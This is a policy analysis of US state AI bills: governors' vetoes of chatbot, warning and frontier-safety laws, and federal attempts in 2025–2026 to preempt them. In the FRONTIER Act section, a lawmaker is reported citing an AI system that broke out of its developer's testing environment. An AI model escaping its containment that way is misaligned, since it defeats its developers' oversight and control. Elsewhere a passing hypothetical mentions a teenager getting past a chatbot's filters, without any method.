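Vetoes would be rare if both sides knew each other's limits, but legislators often have to guess what the governor will accept. If they pass the strongest bill they think the governor will sign and have guessed too high, the governor will veto it. They may then return with a weaker bill, as McNerney did with the No Robo Bosses bills. A governor can exploit this by vetoing an acceptable bill to get a weaker one later. Legislators also sometimes pass a bill they expect the governor to veto so that voters will blame the governor.

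A single scale doesn't account for the many clauses in a real bill. A sponsor can cut a bill heavily without touching the clause the governor dislikes.

### How often governors veto and legislatures override

| State and period | Bills vetoed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2019–2025 | 931 of 6,641 | 14% | Micheli |
| California, 2025 | 123 of 917 | 13% | Micheli |
| New York, 2022 | 166 of 1,010 | 16% | New York Focus |
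| New York, 2025 | 140 of 856 | 16% | New York Focus |
| Colorado, 2026 | 12 of 448, with a few days left to act | 3% | Axios |

Governor Newsom's yearly veto rate ranged from 8 to 17 percent, according to *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* by Micheli (2025), a lobbyist and law teacher. That is not high for California, where governors vetoed an average of 17.4 percent of bills over 42 years (Micheli, *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?*, 2025).

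Governors nationally veto 4.4 percent of bills, according to MultiState. Newsom and Hochul each veto bills at more than three times that rate, while Polis's rate is below the national one. A veto from Polis is therefore a stronger sign that the governor particularly disliked the bill than a veto from Newsom or Hochul.

New York's veto rate understates Hochul's influence. She vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 bills in 2025, or 27 percent, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). More than 60 of the 140 bills she vetoed had passed unanimously.

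Unanimous passage doesn't prevent a veto in New York, but it might make one less likely. Whether it does depends on how many of the 856 bills passed unanimously. If 60 percent did, Hochul vetoed about 12 percent of the unanimous bills and 23 percent of the others. If only 30 percent did, she vetoed about 23 percent of the unanimous bills and 13 percent of the others.

Hochul blamed about half of her 2025 vetoes on a lack of money. Legislators can safely vote for a popular benefit if they expect the governor to refuse to pay for it. This may explain some of the unanimous votes. Most AI bills aimed at companies cost the state little, so governors usually have to give other reasons for vetoing them.

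Overrides are "unheard of" in Albany, New York Focus reports, and legislators who want something from the governor in the next budget have good reason not to attempt one. California's legislature formally takes up each veto, and the California State Senate (2025) lists the vetoed bills in its daily file, but successful overrides are rare there, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. Passing a bill again doesn't guarantee a signature either. CalMatters found that in 2025 Newsom vetoed six bills he had vetoed before.

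Kentucky's driverless-vehicle law is an exception. It was enacted over Governor Beshear's veto, although only 62 percent of the legislators who voted had supported it on final passage. Kentucky's low override threshold and the governor's minority-party status mattered more than the size of the vote.

### New York's AI accuracy warnings

In 2024, Meta's chatbot generated false sexual harassment allegations against New York lawmakers. Two of them, Queens Democrats Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, responded with a bill that would require chatbots to warn users about possible errors. City & State (2024) reported that companies could have faced penalties of up to $100,000.

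The bill became narrower over the next two years. The version introduced in 2025 set a penalty of $25,000 and required a warning that output might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate." The final version, A 3411, cut the penalty to $1,000 and dropped the word "inappropriate," according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). It also dropped a requirement that the warning "consistently apprise" users, which might have meant repeating the warning.

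The remaining duty would have required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output might be inaccurate. ChatGPT already shows such a notice. But the $1,000 fine would have applied separately to each user who did not get the notice, so a company that left it out for 20,000 users could have owed $20 million.

New York's Senate passed an early version of the generative AI warnings bill 60–1 in March 2025, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025), and the final version 58–2 a year later, according to PRIA's *Requires notices on generative artificial intelligence systems*. An override needs the votes of 42 of the 63 senators. The bill also passed the Assembly easily.

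On November 20, 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings. According to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), she wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but that the bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" to all generative systems. She objected that it would cover artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, which she said might violate the First Amendment.

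Companies had lobbied against the bill for months. The American Fintech Council (2026) told Hochul in August that the bill imposed a "one-size-fits-all notice" and might make customers distrust accurate information about their own accounts. The trade association CCIA (2026) argued that people would learn to ignore constant warnings and that the bill would compel companies to speak. It also objected to the phrases "inappropriate" and "consistently apprise," which legislators had already removed.

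Hochul's use of the Fintech Council's phrase is weak evidence of the council's influence, because "one-size-fits-all" is a common objection. Her concern about artistic work may have come more from Netflix and the Motion Picture Association, which also lobbied her. Her constitutional argument was plausible but not compelling. A federal district court had upheld another New York law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set a price, though an appeal was pending when legislators passed A 3411.

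Four days after the veto, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). A ban is a much heavier burden than a notice, but this one covers only one kind of children's product. Hochul may therefore care more about how many products a bill covers than about how strict it is. The subject view explains the two decisions equally well, since more people will defend a novelist's use of AI than a chatbot in a toy.

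After the veto, Vanel hopes to agree on a compromise over warnings with Hochul's office in 2027. Some provisions of the Senate bill had already become law as part of the companion chatbot rules in the 2025–26 state budget, according to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025).

### Two chatbot bills on the same day

California offers a closer test of whether a narrower bill is less likely to be vetoed, because the same governor decided on two bills on the same subject on the same day. On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, and hours later vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Both legislators were Democrats, and both bills were about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

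AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom objected in his veto message that the restrictions were broad enough to amount to an unintended total ban for minors.

SB 243 mostly requires precautions. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them that the chatbot is AI, repeat this every three hours with a suggestion to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. People can sue over violations.

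Suppose a 15-year-old finds a phrase that gets past a chatbot's filters and draws it into a sexual conversation. Under SB 243, the company has probably complied if its filters were reasonable. Under AB 1064, the company could not have offered the teenager the chatbot unless it could ensure that this would not happen, which is hard for any developer to promise about a system that responds to anything a user types.

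The comparison supports narrower drafting, but the two decisions were not independent. SB 243 may have helped to defeat AB 1064, the stronger bill, because signing SB 243 let Newsom veto AB 1064 and still say that he had protected children that day. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025), presented the state as a leader in "both safeguarding kids and encouraging innovation." Vetoing AB 1064 would have been harder if it had been the only chatbot bill on his desk.

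The vetoed bill also had determined opponents. Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* reports that the vetoes and signatures followed "weeks of lobbying." Companies tend to fight hardest against the broadest bills, so the comparison cannot show how much of the veto was due to Newsom's dislike of broad rules and how much to the companies' influence on him.

Supporters of AB 1064 promised to try again the following year, and California went further in 2026. On September 10, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's use of social media and AI. Chatbot operators must now assess risks before releasing a product, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The package also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*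 (2026). Other laws ban addictive social media feeds for children under 16 and set penalties of up to $1 million per child for large social media companies that negligently harm children.

Newsom was therefore willing to sign stricter rules than those in SB 243 11 months after he vetoed AB 1064. The political setting had changed, as Meta had agreed weeks earlier to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it designed features to addict children. Newsom was also expected to run for president and wanted attention for his AI laws, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). Better drafting may also have helped, because duties to assess risks and limit sessions are easier to meet than a duty to rule out certain conversations.

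### When cuts have and have not won a signature

Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 947, the narrower successors to SB 1047 and SB 7, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to weaken it. But Polis vetoed Colorado's second, weaker truck bill, Lamont blocked Connecticut's second, weaker AI bill, and Hochul vetoed the accuracy-warning bill even after legislators cut the penalty in the version introduced in 2025 by 96 percent.

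The successful cuts removed something the governor had objected to. SB 947 dropped the two kinds of clause that Newsom had specifically criticized. Wiener worked with the governor's office on SB 53, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Colorado's second truck bill had an expiry date but still required a human driver, which Polis opposed. New York legislators reduced the fine for a missing warning but still required the warning for every generative system.

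This pattern fits the bargaining account, though it is easier to see afterward than to predict. When legislators narrowed that bill, Hochul had not yet published a veto message on accuracy warnings. If Vanel's next version exempts artistic tools and applies only to general-purpose chatbots, it will meet her stated objections. A veto of that version would suggest that those objections were not her real reasons.

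### The main bills compared

The table ranks bills by the share of yes votes among all votes cast in both chambers on final passage. The last row covers the California chatbot bills, included to test the effect of narrower drafting rather than majority size.

| Bill | Governor's party | Yes votes | What it covered | Main opponents | Outcome and stated reason | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
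| Minnesota nudification ban | Democratic | 99% | One kind of image | Few before passage | Became law | Subject |
| Illinois SB 315 | Democratic | 97% | Safety plans, reports and audits for a few companies | TechNet | Signed | Interests |
| New York A 3411 | Democratic | 97% (Senate only) | One notice on every generative AI system | Technology, fintech and film groups | Vetoed: too broad; free speech | Interests or governor |
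| California AB 2286 | Democratic | 96% | Safety operators in heavy vehicles | Driverless-vehicle companies | Vetoed: out of step with other places | Governor |
| Louisiana HB 459 | Republican | 93% | Disclosure in political ads | Some House members | Signed | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Democratic | 89% | Safety plans, reports and a ban on unsafe releases for a few companies | Technology groups and investors | Signed after a rewrite: not specific enough | Governor |
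| Colorado HB26-1286 | Democratic | 88% | Drivers in commercial vehicles | Driverless-vehicle companies | Vetoed: would slow innovation | Governor |
| California SB 53 | Democratic | 85% | Safety plans and reports for a few companies | Most Senate Republicans | Signed | Interests or governor |
| Louisiana SB 97 | Republican | 85% | Disclosure of election deepfakes | About a fifth of the House | Vetoed: free speech; more study needed | None |
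| California SB 947 | Democratic | 77% | Human review of discipline and firing | Business groups and local governments | Signed | Governor, in part |
| California SB 1047 | Democratic | About 76% | Safety plans, audits and a ban on unsafe releases for a few companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Vetoed: judged models by size, not risk | Interests or governor |
| California SB 7 | Democratic | 74% | Notices and human review for all employers | Business groups and local governments | Vetoed: too broad | Interests or governor |
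| Kentucky HB 7 | Democratic | 62% | Permission for driverless vehicles | Teamsters | Vetoed: safety; overridden | Party |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Republican | 52% | Risk duties for AI used in many important decisions | Republican legislators | Vetoed: burden on small firms | Party |
| California AB 1064 and SB 243 | Democratic | – | A conditional ban for minors; notices and precautions | Technology companies | AB 1064 vetoed as too broad; SB 243 signed | Governor |

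Party is a good predictor in Virginia and Kentucky, where governors vetoed bills that the other party had passed. It predicts that Newsom would sign SB 947, but it also predicts that he would sign SB 7, which he vetoed. Most of the other vetoes in the table came from Democratic governors whose own party controlled the legislature.

The bill's subject explains Minnesota's vote better than anything else. For Illinois, the clearest difference from SB 1047 is that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Lobbying explains less about Hochul's two decisions. NetChoice, a trade association, opposed both bills, and its policy director wrote to ask her to veto the RAISE Act (Hedger, 2025, *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*). She signed the RAISE Act after a rewrite and vetoed the accuracy-warning bill.

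The governor's position fits more rows of the table than any other explanation, partly because it is the most flexible one. The strongest cases for it are the second truck bills in California and Colorado, where each governor's position was known in advance.

Louisiana's two disclosure bills fit none of the four explanations. The governor, majority party, subject and main opponents were much the same for both bills, and none of the explanations covers the possibility that Landry might have wanted more time. Newsom's signing of SB 947 also fits poorly, since only his specific objections to SB 7 help to explain it.

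### Why the table cannot settle the question

The table is not reliable evidence on whether large majorities help prevent vetoes, because including or omitting a few bills changes the result too much. Governors vetoed four of the nine bills in the table with more than 80 percent support, and four of the five with less. The table leaves out three other vetoed bills that had more than 80 percent support: California's first truck bill, Colorado's first truck bill and Louisiana's ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates. With those added, governors vetoed seven of the 12 bills with more than 80 percent support.

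The table also heavily overrepresents well-known vetoes. Newsom vetoed 13 percent of the bills he received in 2025, but more than half the bills in the table were vetoed. Routine AI laws rarely attract reporters or national lobbyists. *California Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, lists privacy, AI and advertising bills at the end of California's 2026 session and shows that Newsom vetoed only one, a privacy bill.

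Veto threats have much of their effect before a bill reaches the governor. The table omits Connecticut's two broad AI bills because Lamont's opposition stopped them in the House. Other sponsors weaken their bills in private to get them signed, which makes governors look more agreeable than they were.

Those private negotiations can even make narrowing a bill look harmful when it helps. Suppose a governor likes ten bills and dislikes ten others. Sponsors leave the first ten unchanged, and the governor signs nine. They narrow the other ten, and the governor signs four but would have signed only one without the cuts. Narrowing quadrupled the number signed in the second group, yet the governor signed 40 percent of the narrowed bills and 90 percent of the unchanged ones.

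A governor's decisions also affect one another, though the table treats each as separate. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 947 but angered some unions by vetoing bills on pensions and working from home (Walters, 2026, *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes*). He may have been balancing labor's wins against its losses. Hochul has long tried to satisfy both unions and industry (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY*). In December 2025, she signed several technology bills and rejected one on health-data privacy.

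Vote margins and bill text also don't show a governor's personal relations with a bill's sponsor. After Hochul vetoed several bills by Senator James Skoufis, a source in her communications office suggested advocates might want "a different sponsor" the next year, according to Capitol Pressroom's *Skoufis and the Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Legislative Day*. Her spokesperson said she judges all bills on their merits.

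### What better data would include

A useful dataset would start with every AI bill introduced in the 50 states, including those that died in committee. For each version of a bill, it would record the companies and products covered, the requirements and the penalties. Coders should judge these without knowing whether the governor signed the bill, because they may be tempted to call a vetoed bill "broad".

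The dataset would also need every roll call by party, the dated positions of companies and unions, and anything the governor had said about the subject before the vote. Outcomes should include chapter amendments, threatened vetoes and override attempts as well as signatures and vetoes. Researchers could learn about some of the private bargaining through interviews and public-records requests, but not all of it.

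The best comparisons would hold most things constant. Legislators often copy bills from other states, so researchers could compare how different governors treat nearly identical bills. They could also track a bill that returns under a new governor, or compare states that need only a majority to override with states that need two-thirds. If large majorities deter vetoes by making an override likely, the effect should be stronger in states where legislatures actually override vetoes.

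Even a complete dataset would take years to become informative. At the national veto rate, the 159 AI laws that states enacted in 2025 would mean about seven vetoes that year. The real number is probably higher, because California and New York pass many AI bills and their governors veto more than most. Researchers could get more cases sooner by including privacy, social media and other technology bills, though governors may not treat those the same way as AI bills.

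## Whether Washington will override state frontier AI laws

Congress can override a state's frontier safety law even after the governor signs it. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from regulating AI, first with a moratorium, then through the annual defense bill and an executive order. None of these efforts overrode the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill that would replace those laws with similar federal rules.

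### One national standard or many

The best argument for a single standard begins with the fact that a developer trains one frontier model and offers it in every state, so it cannot easily run one safety process for California and another for Illinois. The strictest state therefore sets the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that many state efforts "reflect serious work" but that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines." The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that state officials lack, and it can restrict a model nationwide.

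The best argument for the states is that Congress has never passed a frontier safety law. If it blocked state laws without replacing them, the public would have to rely on companies' voluntary promises. States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored companies' own practices had become law. These modest laws could serve as a blueprint for Congress.

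So far the patchwork of state laws is not very burdensome for frontier developers. The three laws use the same thresholds for computing power, revenue and damage. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours, describes its safety plan in detail and hires an outside auditor every year would meet most of the main duties in all three states. The argument for uniformity is stronger when it concerns future laws. If ten states each required a different kind of audit, a developer could face ten audits of the same safety plan every year.

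Much of the dispute is about whether a federal law should be a floor, which sets minimum duties that states can add to, or a ceiling, which stops states from adding anything. Companies would have a single set of rules only under a ceiling, but states would then be unable to respond when Congress does not act.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have blocked most state laws that limited or regulated AI, including those on automated decision systems, but spared laws that made AI easier to use. It would therefore have covered many laws unrelated to frontier safety, such as those on hiring software.

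Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But a budget bill has to concern federal money, so senators tied the moratorium to broadband grants.

Several Republicans objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn feared it would block Tennessee's law protecting singers' voices and state laws on children's safety. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri did not want to shield large technology companies from the states. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium and leave the decision to the states. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and would have voted no if she had known.

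Blackburn briefly agreed with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main Senate backer, on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and people's likenesses. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1.

That vote overstates the opposition to preemption, because the moratorium's supporters had little reason to defend it after the compromise collapsed. Even Cruz voted to remove it. But the vote does show that Republican leaders could not unite their party behind a moratorium that offered no federal rules in return.

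Supporters of preemption tried again within five months. On November 17, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes almost every year. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes preemption. Quinlan described the language as another attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In a November 26 letter to congressional leaders, released by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), opponents objected to a "sweeping moratorium" in the defense bill. This attempt also failed, and Hayden counts it as preemption's second legislative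 defeat.

### What the executive order can and cannot do

Trump then acted without Congress. In a December 2025 order, he created the task force to sue states and told the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband funds. He also asked White House officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

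These exemptions limit only the proposed federal law. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or White House staff from lobbying against one. The child-protection rules in Utah's frontier bill, HB 286, therefore gave it no formal protection when the White House told state senators to reject it.

An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and an order is none of these. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his instruction did not bind Texas, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him the power to override the state's rules. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation, but only under authority Congress has given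 it.

The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. MultiState (2025) expected the order to have little immediate effect on state laws and to face legal challenges. It noted that the order singled out Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which legislators scaled back in 2026.

The threat to broadband funds might lead a state to change its AI laws even if a court would have upheld them. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the program's purpose. A state that lost money over its AI laws could argue that Congress never made AI policy a condition of building broadband networks.

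The administration also pressured politicians directly. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes this as a third tactic, after federal legislation and the order, aimed at Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. In March 2026 the White House published the policy framework that Trump had promised in the order. In it, the White House defended preemption partly by pointing to "woke" laws in Democratic states, Hayden writes, and named New York's RAISE Act as an example.

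The administration does not oppose all regulation of frontier models. Brennen reports that by July it had restricted or delayed the release of some of the newest ones on national-security grounds. That weakens the claim that these models are too economically important to regulate, but it is consistent with the view that the federal government, not the states, should regulate them.

### The argument from interstate commerce

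The main constitutional argument against state frontier AI laws is that they burden trade between states. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not interfere with that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

Courts usually strike down state laws that favor local businesses over those from other states. The frontier laws do not do this. California's applies to developers wherever they are based, and many of the largest have their headquarters in the state.

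Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down even a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." Critics of the frontier laws can argue that a developer must change how it manages a model everywhere to satisfy one state, while the local benefit is a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen.

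The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), makes that argument hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it controls business outside the state. The farmers also lost 5–4 on the balancing test.

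Frontier developers would probably have a weaker case than the farmers in *Ross*. The farmers had to rebuild barns, while the state frontier laws mostly require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits. New York's legislature has found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks, which makes the extra burden on them even smaller. The laws' benefit is harder to measure, but several justices in *Ross* doubted that judges could weigh a financial cost against a moral or social benefit.

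The argument still has some chance of success. Four justices would have let the farmers' case continue, and a majority of the court still accepted some form of balancing. A developer also cannot confine a safety plan to Californians the way a farmer can raise some pigs only for California. The challenge would be much stronger if two states imposed conflicting duties, for example if one required a company to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.

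Companies might do better with a First Amendment claim that a state is forcing them to speak, since all three laws require them to publish safety plans. That claim does not depend on showing any effect on other states.

### Whether federal pressure changed what states passed

Brennen's mid-year figures from New York University are the best available evidence on how states responded in 2026. They include a separate count of data center laws.

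| By July 1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| Data center laws enacted | 27 | 28 |
| States with at least one new AI law | 39 | 29 |
| AI laws per state that passed any | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The total fell by 10 percent, but the number of states passing AI laws fell by a quarter. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some states from acting without greatly reducing the total.

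The legislative calendar explains part of the drop. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so their legislatures had little chance to pass anything in 2026. If all four had passed AI laws by July 2025, they would account for four of the ten states in the drop. Another ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session on July 1, so only about seven legislatures had met and finished without passing an AI law.

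Brennen also checked whether states with more broadband money at stake were more cautious. States that had passed AI laws in 2026 were due an average of $742.2 million from the BEAD program, and the others $920.9 million, as one would expect if the threat worked. But he calculated that the pattern would reverse once California passed a law, with averages of $873.7 million for states with laws and $779.6 million for states without.

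Those last two figures appear to be swapped. California's allocation is about $1.86 billion. Adding it to the 29 states that had already acted brings their average to (29 × 742.2 + 1,864) ÷ 30, or $779.6 million. The states *without* laws would then average $873.7 million, so including California narrows the gap but does not reverse it.

Texas matters even more because it has the largest allocation, about $3.3 billion. It almost certainly belongs to the group without a new law, since its legislature was not due to meet. Without Texas, the other 19 states in that group average about $745 million, slightly less than the states with laws. So Brennen is right that there is no simple link between broadband money and AI laws, despite the apparent error.

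The subjects of the laws changed more clearly than their number. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, many of them meant to protect children, and placed more restrictions on data centers, in line with the order's exemptions. But states were already moving toward these subjects. California and New York had passed chatbot laws in 2025, and rising electricity bills gave legislators a separate reason to regulate data centers.

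Broad bills against algorithmic discrimination did badly in 2026, as they had in 2025, most of which came before the order. Two states enacted frontier safety laws in 2025 and one did in 2026, so one more signature in 2026 would have erased the difference.

The White House memo on Utah's HB 286 is better evidence of federal influence than any of these totals, because it targeted a single bill. But Illinois passed a stronger bill less than three months after HB 286 died. Federal pressure probably works best on legislators who need the president's goodwill. If so, it mostly affects states that have not yet passed frontier laws and does little to weaken existing ones.

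### The June 2026 draft

The next proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a plan for what it called "reverse federalism," which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The plan came out the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

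Two days later Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, backed by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States could still have applied their general laws to AI companies and regulated what happened after a model was released. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

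The line between development and release is not always clear. A state could keep a rule that a chatbot must remind users it is not human, because that rule applies after release. But a law requiring a company to train its chatbot never to encourage self-harm would regulate training to prevent a harm that occurs after release. The Future of Privacy Forum expected that courts and regulators would have to settle such cases.

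The draft would clearly affect the state frontier laws. Trahan's office said the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Her office also said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks.

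In return, the draft would have adopted most of the states' requirements and exceeded them in some respects. Large developers would have had to hire federally licensed auditors every six months. Those auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors check whether the company has followed the law and its own plan. Violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day. But developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, as in California, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

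The federal safety duties and audits would have expired after three years, along with the ban on state rules, unless Congress renewed the law. State laws usually become enforceable again when preemption ends, as long as the state has not repealed them. The expiry date therefore protected the states better than a permanent ban would have, but it gave companies less of the certainty the sponsors had promised.

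Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum rules into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify the authority it took from the states.

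Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considered the draft the best federal frontier framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good as written. His objection matters more than a general defense of states' rights because he accepted that the federal safety rules were good.

### The FRONTIER Act

The same six sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

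The new preemption clause covers fewer subjects. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risk, undergoing outside audits of how they manage it, and reporting safety incidents. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, apply their general laws and set rules for their own agencies.

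The bill is, however, worse for the state frontier laws than the June draft in one respect. It drops the three-year limit on preemption, so the ban would last until Congress changed it. The sponsors narrowed the clause mainly by sparing other kinds of state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

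A state might argue in court that a law already in force imposes no "new" obligation and can stay. The ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, suggests otherwise. So does the sponsors' summary, but it is not part of the statute.

State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the federal rules. The June draft had included federal protection against retaliation.

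The bill would also do several things that the three states do not:

- It would cover developers that spend heavily but earn little. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI development over three years would need a safety plan and a yearly audit. Under the state laws, it would probably fall below the $500 million revenue threshold.
- The very largest developers would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their precautions were adequate.
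- The secretary of commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals possible. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is narrower than the bans on unsafe releases in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, because it would take effect only if the government acted. But it would let the government stop a dangerous model, which none of the signed state laws does. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the bill's safety duties.

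The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft because it thought the preemption clause reached too far. The group later called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)," according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption.

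The table compares the main federal attempts.

| Attempt | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal rules in their place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI | Ten years, then five in a proposed compromise | None | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | – | None | Threat of lawsuits and lost funds |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits, also for three years | Sponsors revised it |
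| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry date | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and emergency orders | Sent to two House committees |

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September.

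### Company agreements and the midterm elections

In late September, Trump instead announced a "morally binding" safety agreement with AI executives. The agreement could not displace any state law, because it was neither a statute nor a treaty, but it could still help opponents of state regulation argue that new laws are unnecessary. However, a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and no court will stop it, which weakens that argument.

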